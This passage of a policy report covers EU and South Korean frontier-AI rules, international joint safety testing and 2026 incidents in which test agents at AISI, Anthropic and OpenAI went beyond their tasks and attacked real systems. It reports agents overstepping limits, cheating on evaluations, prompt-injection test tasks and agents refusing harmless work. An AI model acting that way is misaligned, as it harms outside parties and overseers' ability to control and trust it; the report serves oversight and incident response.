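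A recall is the harshest measure for a company that runs its model on its own servers. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. For an open-weight model, a recall would stop further official downloads but leave existing copies in use.

### The Code of Practice and its documentation form

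The AI Act states developers' duties in general terms, so independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a more detailed guide, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the law.

The transparency chapter, reproduced in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l’uso dell’IA per finalità generali* (2025), commits signatories to keeping up-to-date documentation on each model. They can use a standard Model Documentation Form, which follows the information requirements in the AI Act's annexes. Its main fields cover:

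- the model's name, release date, licence and methods of distribution
- its architecture, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- its intended uses and the rules for acceptable use
- how the developer trained it, and the main design choices
- the type and origin of the training data
- the computing power and energy used

A company that wants to build a product on the model can see the descriptive fields, such as the intended uses and the type of training data. The fields on training methods, computing power and energy are for the AI Office and national authorities, which have to request them. Developers do not have to publish the form.

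A bank choosing a model for its chatbot could learn from the form which uses the developer allows and what kinds of data the model was trained on, but not how the model performed in safety tests. For models with systemic risk, those results belong in two further documents under the safety and security chapter.

### The Safety and Security Framework

The Safety and Security Framework is a company's plan for all of its advanced models. It explains how the company will assess risks, who is responsible, and what would make a risk unacceptable. It also defines tiers for each type of serious risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has already reached.

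For cyber-attacks, a company might set one tier at finding known software flaws and the next at completing a long attack on a corporate network. It would have to describe the protections needed at each tier and estimate when one of its models might reach the next. It would also have to leave a safety margin, because its testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, the model may improve later, or the safeguards may fail.

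The company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. This resembles the capability scaling that the British government recommended in 2023, but European regulators can now examine how a company applies it. Each company still chooses its own tiers. If one company set its highest cyber tier at a 32-step attack and another set it at an attack on a power grid, the same model could be unacceptable under the first plan but acceptable under the second.

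The company must finish the Framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the Framework. It must then review the Framework at least every 12 months, or earlier if something seriously undermines it, such as an incident involving a similar model.

### What a Model Report has to prove

In the Model Report, the developer explains why a particular model's remaining risks are acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. This makes the report similar to a safety case, although the Code does not require a diagram of claims and evidence.

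Its section on evaluations is much more specific than the optional "Evaluation" field in NIST's draft template. The developer has to include all results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe:

- how it conducted each evaluation, and which tasks it used
- how it scored the answers
- how it drew out the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where these exist, and between versions and test settings
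- what access and resources its own testers and outside evaluators had

It also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, these could be transcripts of whole runs. The AI Office can use the samples to check whether a reported success was real or the result of cheating.

Five samples will often miss the problem, though. If a model cheated in 10% of a large number of runs, the chance that at least one of five random transcripts shows it is

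1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With 50 transcripts, the chance rises above 99%. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, and the developer must supply any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

The AI Office normally receives the report by the day the model goes on sale. If the company acts in good faith and first sends an interim version, it can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The company therefore does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval, as it would if it were applying for a licence, but the Office can object after release.

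The public sees much less than regulators do. Companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. The Code may therefore give regulators comparable records on different models but leave outside researchers with too little information to compare them.

### When outside evaluators must test a model

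Signatories normally have to bring in qualified independent evaluators before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the two exceptions. A signatory does not need independent evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the signatory cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. It must justify either exception in the Model Report.

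The second exception could matter a lot, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few organisations can carry out such assessments rigorously and securely. A developer that contacted one busy evaluator a week before release could claim that nobody was available. The AI Office will have to decide whether that request counts as a reasonable effort.

Under the Code, evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, some of its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. The British institute has to ask companies for similar access. But *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), points out that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. It also warns that outside evaluators often receive too little access, information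 and time for rigorous tests.

The Code is more detailed about testing after release. Unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must not train on their test material without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. These terms would help a small university team that could not otherwise pay for thousands of test runs or risk a lawsuit.

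### Who signed the Code

According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it committed to the Framework and Model Report but not to the Model Documentation Form.

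A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can demonstrate compliance in other ways. Meta could, for example, describe its tests in a document of its own design. The AI Office would then have to determine whether that document contains the same information as a Model Report, so its records would be easier to compare among signatories than across the whole industry.

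### From information requests to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date fits better, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

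The Commission sent one set of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal talks. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some leading developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

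The Commission then turned to the agents that had escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked outside organisations.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | The Commission asks both companies about the incidents |
| 6 November 2026 | It sends them further questions |
| 24 November 2026 | It receives their replies |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | It may open formal proceedings |

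Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* attributes the last step to unnamed sources. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission had imposed no penalty.

In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

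Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that her officials had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

This is a problem for the Code's reporting deadlines, which start when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September. If this had happened to a European agency and counted as a serious breach, the AI Office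 should have received a report by 17 August, still 59 days after the intrusion.

### Does the law cover a model that is still being tested?

The AI Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover models in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as a central question in the inquiry.

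A Commission official told reporters that the rules would not apply during testing but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad reading that could lead to the first court battles over the Act. Another option, according to Bloomberg's sources, is to treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

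The Code's text gives the Commission some support. Signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release, and promise to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, so a court would still have to decide what the Act covers.

Under the official's reading, the AI Office could penalise a company after its agent attacked a European website, but it would have less power to inspect a badly secured test environment beforehand. The threat of a fine would still give the company a reason to secure the environment.

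### South Korea's high threshold and delayed fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act sets rules for transparency, the safety of frontier models, and the management of "high-impact" systems in sensitive fields, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. The safety rules are in Article 32. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall under both the safety rules and the high-impact rules.

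Under Article 32, developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These duties depend on the computing power used in training, and the government's decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's.

A common rule of thumb shows how much difference this makes. It estimates training compute as

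C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that this model posed systemic risk, but the model would fall below South Korea's threshold. A model with twice as many parameters, trained on twice as much data, would need about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed both thresholds.

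Neither threshold includes the computing power that an agent uses to carry out a task. A Korean company could therefore run a model below the threshold with tools that use a lot of computing power and have no duties under Article 32.

The Act also gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the institute will oversee safety and trustworthiness assessments. The ministry handles enforcement and can order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety. British MPs have proposed a similar division of roles for the UK.

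The fines are small. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives a maximum of 30 million won, or about US$21,000. The ministry can fine a company that fails to tell users about its use of AI, lacks a required domestic representative, refuses an inspection or disobeys a corrective order. Skipping a risk assessment is not on that list, so a developer that did so would face a fine only if it also ignored an order to correct the failure. A suspension would cost a large AI company far more than the fine.

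The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* announced a grace period of at least one year for fines. During the consultation, some respondents wanted the duties themselves suspended. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry refused but promised flexible enforcement.

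The ministry is generally deferring both investigations and fines in 2026, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. Companies still have a legal duty during this period, but they face little outside pressure to show that they have met it. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. The government mainly argues that companies need time to adapt. It has also promised them consulting and financial support for safety certifications and impact assessments, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*.

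A grace period makes sense for a small firm unsure whether its recruitment software counts as high-impact, but it is harder to justify for a developer that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, because that developer can also afford a risk assessment.

### Comparable records or immature methods

The Frontier Model Forum says assessors design and analyse tests so differently that their results are hard to compare. Legal duties can make companies record the same things, which would address this problem.

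Suppose one company reports that its agent completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs, and another reports 1 of 10. The second model would look safer even if its agent could use only 10 million tokens per run and the first could use 100 million. The scores would not be comparable, because the Code does not prescribe a common test or budget. But the Model Reports must explain how the testers drew out each model's abilities, so they might show the difference in budgets. The AI Office could then ask the second company for more evidence or test the model itself.

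The main objection to legal rules is that the science of evaluation is too young. If the law had required the microbiology questions that the British institute used in early 2024, companies might still be running them long after better tests appeared. Companies would also have a reason to train their models for the official test.

The Code largely avoids this problem because it fixes what companies must report but lets them choose the tests. It requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and lets companies use other methods if they can show equal or better safety. Companies must update a Model Report when new evaluation methods cast serious doubt on the old results. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The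 fixed numbers mostly concern deadlines and samples, so they will not become obsolete as quickly as a benchmark.

This flexibility makes the rules harder to enforce, because a company accused of using an outdated test can dispute what the state of the art was. The Code defines "best practice" as what developers of these advanced models accept as best, so the companies under supervision help set the standard. Published protocols from government institutes could give the AI Office an independent basis for challenging these companies. For example, if a company had tested an agent with too few tokens, the AI Office could cite the British work on computing budgets.

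The argument about immature methods is therefore stronger against a law that names particular tests than against the European Code. It also applies more to South Korea's compute threshold, because developers can find ways to train more capable models with less compute. The government can change the threshold by decree, but the law will miss some capable models until it does.

A greater weakness in the EU is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. In an open letter reported by Uuk, three organisations, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office has the legal power to verify them, but a few dozen people would have to choose which claims to check, obtain access and repeat the tests while companies kept releasing new models.

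## Joint tests and shared guidance from the international network

The AI Office could check more claims with its few dozen testers if it could rely on tests already done in London or Singapore. Testers in different countries would then have to use similar methods and keep records that others can check. The Network's members have been working on both problems since November 2024.

### Ten members and a new name

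The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched the group in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its mission statement describes the members as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The U.S. Department of Commerce, which co-hosted the launch meeting, announced a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-made images.

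Members confirmed the present name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, according to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (9 December 2025). The UK became the Network's coordinator at the same time. British officials said the new name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, while MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) drew attention to the missing word. The Network's work seems to have changed less than its name, since members had already run both of their large joint tests and had said each time that they cared more about how to test than about the scores.

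One or more institutes lead each exercise, and the others contribute translations, test runs or analysis. The San Diego meeting and a later one in Seoul in July 2026 took place alongside large AI research conferences, so members could also consult academics and companies.

### Ten languages and an AI judge

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a small pilot before the network's launch, and NIST announced its findings in San Francisco. The pilot included results in Swahili and Yoruba, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no documented African role in analysing those results.

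The second exercise, in early 2025, had a cybersecurity part and a multilingual part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual tests and lists every member except the United States as a participant. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, then human annotators did the same, and the human judgement counted where the two disagreed.

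On average, one model gave acceptable answers to 85.1% of prompts and the other to 73.7%. The participants did not reveal which model got which score, so a company choosing between the two cannot use the result. Answers in other languages were generally slightly less safe than answers in English, except on privacy, where English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below it for the other. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably.

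The AI judge was much less reliable in some languages than in others.

| Language | Answers on which the AI judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

Most often, a model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair needed to be in. The judge called this acceptable, while the human annotator thought the tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

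Such errors make a model look safer than it is. If every disagreement in Japanese had gone in that direction, a model with a true rate of 75% would have scored about 94%.

Translation caused other problems. Canada translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, but its annotators judged the answers by the laws and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use were no longer valid in that setting. The participants concluded that literal translation was not enough because names, places and cultural references also had to suit the people who would use the model.

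### Agents that refuse, comply or get stuck

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, again without the United States. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the one on cybersecurity.

In Singapore's strand, two unnamed models worked as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, while Cantonese and Malay had dropped out. The agents used simulated tools, so nothing they did affected anyone outside the test. They faced three kinds of situation:

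- A user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent had to refuse.
- A user made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction that the agent had to ignore.
- A user made a harmless request that was unclear or risky, such as posting a list of tweets of which one contained a password. The agent had to ask first or leave the password out.

The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, and between 33% and 57% depending on the language. The smaller one averaged 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. A low score could mean that an agent was unsafe, too cautious or not very capable, because refusing a harmless request also counted as a failure, as did being unable to use the tools in some situations. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

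Small differences between languages also mean little, because each agent tried each task only once and the 95% margin of error for a 46% pass rate on 156 tasks is about ±8 percentage points.

Two AI judges did worse than the single judge in the previous exercise, although the models and tasks had also changed. One disagreed with the human annotators in 15–36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23–41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but both were stricter in Mandarin.

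The annotators sometimes disagreed with each other, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The participants recommended settling such cases before testing starts. They also found that translating software was harder than translating questions. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could fail, and the failure might be counted against the agent.

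### A missing file and a wrong file name

In the cybersecurity strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, called E and F. They used 40 professional-level hacking challenges from Cybench and 79 from another collection, InterCode, with ten attempts at each. Then they changed one setting at a time to see how much each change affected the results.

The choice of challenges mattered most. Model E solved about 68% of the InterCode tasks but only about 11% of those in Cybench. In the main statistical analysis, neither new prompts nor removing one of the agents' tools made a significant difference. Removing the tool had little effect because the agents usually worked around its absence. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's.

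Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling its budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens hardly helped. The transcripts showed that this was because Model E at some point restated almost the same plan instead of trying something new in 55% of its attempts. Model F rarely did this, but it often gave up early.

A year later, the British institute found that larger computing budgets did increase the measured ability of newer agents. The 2025 result was probably right for the models of the time, so testers have to check how much computing each new generation of agents can use effectively.

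Transcripts also revealed faults in the tests. Both agents failed one InterCode task in all ten attempts because the test environment could not download a file, although a tester could open it in an ordinary browser. In another task, the prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Some of those attempts would have failed anyway, but anyone who saw only the scores would have attributed all of the failures to the models.

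### Who designs the tests and who runs them

By November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint exercise published after July 2025. South Korea and Singapore have together tested agents for data leaks, and BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* reports that human and AI judges differed in that test too.

Adan and colleagues also examined what each member did in the three exercises. The lead institutes always ran the models themselves and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the AI Office did so in the exercise on agents. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs. Kenya had a larger role by the third exercise, for which it wrote ten fraud tasks, but others ran those tasks and decided how to score them.

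Dividing the work this way could be sensible, since translating and judging answers in Kiswahili takes skills that Singapore may lack. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles. But the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice the judges' errors had the least control over the method. If the Network wants all its members to be able to test models, it could let each member run at least one part of the next exercise.

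### The first best-practice document

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first shared guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), in time for the Seoul meeting. It is for evaluators from outside the company that developed the model, and it covers existing tests that software or another AI model can score. Much of it builds on NIST AI 800-2, but it goes further on elicitation.

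The steps are much the same as in NIST's draft. Evaluators should try a test on a few items before running it in full. They should score every model's answers the same way, but they may give each model a different prompt if they want to find out the most it can do.

The Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets so that evaluators don't report a score inflated by tuning. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompt and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. With 200 chemistry questions, that could mean 5, 145 and 50. The final score would be more trustworthy but less precise. At 72% correct, the margin of error would be about ±12 points, twice as wide as with all 200 questions. The Network adds that evaluators with a very large set of questions can use a smaller share for tuning.

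Besides basics such as the purpose, the model version, the safeguards and the margin of error, evaluators should keep or report:

- every change to the prompt or settings, with the reason and the effect
- the provider that ran the model
- how they combined several attempts into one score
- full logs of the model's answers and the AI judge's decisions
- any sign in the text that the model recognised the test

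The provider matters because two companies can get different results from the same model if they run it differently, for example if one compresses it to save money. Evaluators should also compare a sample of the AI judge's decisions with human ones, a check that the joint exercises had shown to be necessary.

The document does not cover how to design new tests or interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for detailed advice on agents. It also excludes red-teaming, tests of a model's tendencies and human uplift studies. An evaluator could not learn from its recommendations how to run the British 32-step attack. Members plan to focus on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

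### What members had agreed in February

Five months earlier, the Network had published a shorter consensus statement, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed on eight points. Evaluators should:

- set clear objectives
- make their methods transparent and repeatable
- match the test conditions to the purpose
- check the quality of the design and results
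- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- ensure that results are robust and apply outside the test
- consider different languages and cultures

The July guidance makes several of these much more concrete. For instance, it describes "quality assurance" as small trial runs, reading transcripts and checking the AI judge. But it has no advice on testing in several languages, even though members had used two exercises to learn how. It also doesn't cover presenting results to non-specialists.

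In February, members had left five questions open:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm
- what to prioritise when money and time are short
- which details to keep secret
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole AI systems rather than models

Canada, France, Singapore and the EU's AI Office have since published posts on evaluation practice that do not bind the other members. France advises evaluators to identify the decision their work will inform and begin with quick tests. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, favours as much openness as possible, except for details such as dangerous datasets and jailbreaking methods. Singapore describes how to build realistic tests of whole systems.

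The question about templates remains open, and the July document does not include one. Without one, two evaluators could record the same facts so differently that a third would struggle to compare them.

### Canada, France and agreements between pairs

Canada founded its institute in November 2024 within its industry ministry, with C$50 million over five years, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. In the joint exercises, it worked mainly on Cantonese and Farsi. France's institute is INESIA, the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. For the exercise on agents, France supplied tasks, tested an additional model and tried a simpler prompt for the AI judge.

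Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes closer information sharing, including intelligence channels for sensitive reports, and work on compatible security standards. The two countries will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, without committing to either.

The AI Security Institute also lists a joint statement with Germany from 30 June 2026 on developing advanced AI safely and understanding its risks. Germany is not itself a member of the Network, although the EU is.

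### India and China outside the Network

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 but is not a member of the Network. Members planned to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. They have tested models in Hindi and Telugu, two of the languages in which AI judges did worst. An Indian member could provide annotators and tasks based on how people in India use AI.

In February 2025, China presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing research institutions. China's absence from the Network matters because Chinese companies develop some of the most capable open-weight models, and Network members test these models without a Chinese institute. Fort warned in 2024 that China may not accept a standard written without it.

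### Does any member accept another's result?

Shared methods are meant to spare companies from facing different tests in different countries. They can do this fully only if one country accepts another's result in place of its own test. Neither the Network's guidance nor the renewed UK–Canada partnership commits any country to do so. Britain and Canada want compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, but recognising a practice is different from accepting a test result.

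The closest example is the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, in which two institutes published one set of findings. By contrast, the United States reportedly asked to test new models before the British did. Australia's parliamentary committee has proposed that tests done abroad could satisfy Australian rules. In the EU, a company might offer a British result as evidence about its model, but the AI Office would still have to decide whether it was good enough.

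Chemical safety testing shows what countries would need in order to accept each other's AI test results. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have accepted each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice. Governments inspect the laboratories to check this. The Network has written its first guidelines but has no comparable inspection system. A member that accepted a foreign score would also need the transcripts, because a fault like the wrong file name in InterCode does not show up in the score.

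For now, shared methods can reduce the work of a second test, because a company or institute can reuse the prompts, code and logs from the first. They can also help two institutes work out why their results differ. A company that sells its model in several countries may still have to undergo several tests.

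## Rules for running dangerous tests safely, after the incidents of 2026

Repeating a dangerous test in several countries also repeats its risks. In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) went beyond their assigned tasks and acted against real people or computer systems. Government agencies in Britain, the United States and Australia have since published rules or advice on how to run such tests.

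### Ten runs out of 122

In July AISI compared two simulated networks by having agents built on seven models attack them in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases alert people, rather than any technical barrier, prevented it.

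Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that went beyond the agents' tasks, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates do not show how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its limits, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

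According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. This count is not comparable with AISI's much higher one, because AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, while nobody had intended the models in Anthropic's cases to reach those systems. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed the activity.

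Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the developers' new models were. AISI's findings make that less likely, because AISI has no model to sell and its own security team discovered the activity.

### What AISI changed

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on the morning of 28 July. Within an hour, staff had ended the runs and isolated the machines. OpenAI says AISI told the company on 3 August, six days later. Before publishing its report later that month, AISI notified the software platform GitHub, worked with it to alert affected users, and contacted other affected parties.

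AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and made three commitments before resuming them:

- Staff must justify giving an agent internet access, which had been standard in cyber tests.
- Monitoring must follow an evaluation while it runs, so that staff can stop unwanted actions sooner.
- Designers must assume that a capable model may go beyond its task and limit in advance what it could do. They must also check that the task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it by the intended route.

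Under the third commitment, AISI treats a badly written task as a safety problem. Before then, the main worry about a faulty prompt was that it would distort the score. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Testing protocols therefore need planned reviews, just as developers' safeguards do.

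On 1 October AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that staff had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume "most evaluation activity". AISI called this the first phase and said more security work remained. It had also promised in August to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and was discussing an independent review with METR. On 23 October AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

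### Ten American practices in five stages

The US centre published joint advice with the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, on 16 October. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

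The American work began before AISI's incident. ExecutiveGov traces it to a recommendation in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants. AISI Japan had already added checks for agents to its evaluation guide in July, so the National Law Review is too generous in calling the American text the first government effort of its kind for AI agents. However, the American text focuses much more on what to do when an agent gets out of control.

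| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity. 4. Check and protect the monitoring itself. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and stop the activity. |
| Recover | 7. Confirm and strengthen containment before restarting. |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Inform the public. |

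The fifth practice is close to a documentation standard. An organisation should keep time-stamped records that nobody can secretly alter. The records should be detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent did and any reasoning it wrote down. People should verify the key facts, and investigators should look for similar agents that were involved or had the same faulty controls.

If the incident happened during training, a developer that carelessly trains the model on the episode could reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it. The agencies therefore ask developers to design a recovery process that avoids both outcomes.

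### What counts as a control incident

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks a computer system or its data, so the agencies needed a different term for cases in which the AI system causes the trouble. A "control incident" occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to define the task or keep people in charge. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

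"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. If an attacker hijacks the agent with hidden instructions, the agencies do not count the result as a control incident. The table applies the definitions to four invented events.

| Event during a test | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| An agent with orders to attack a practice server also attacks a real company | Control incident |
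| An agent tries to contact an outsider, but a filter blocks the message | Near-miss |
| An agent leaks data because of an attacker's hidden instruction | Cybersecurity incident only |
| A tester enters the wrong address, and the agent attacks it | Arguably neither, because the operator directed the attack |

The operator's policies can be explicit or implicit. This matters in AISI's case because nobody had explicitly told its agents to leave real people alone. If only explicit policies counted, an operator could keep an event from counting as a control incident by giving vague instructions.

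The last row resembles a test that the company Irregular ran on an OpenAI model. The invented name of a target matched a real website, and the model mistakenly attacked the real site as part of the exercise, according to SC Media. OpenAI or Irregular could argue that the attack was instructed, but the website's owner suffered the same intrusion either way. It is also unclear how to classify an agent that follows instructions left by another misbehaving agent, as happened at AISI, because those instructions came from neither its operator nor a human attacker.

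The definition works well for studying when agents disobey, but less well for deciding which events outsiders should hear about. Damage to someone else's system would be a simpler test for disclosure than whether the agent had instructions.

### Who may restart a test

The agencies want a structured risk assessment before a training run or evaluation. The Vanguard USA reports that an organisation should start or resume one only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies also recommend that outside auditors assess the controls, but leave the decision to the organisation.

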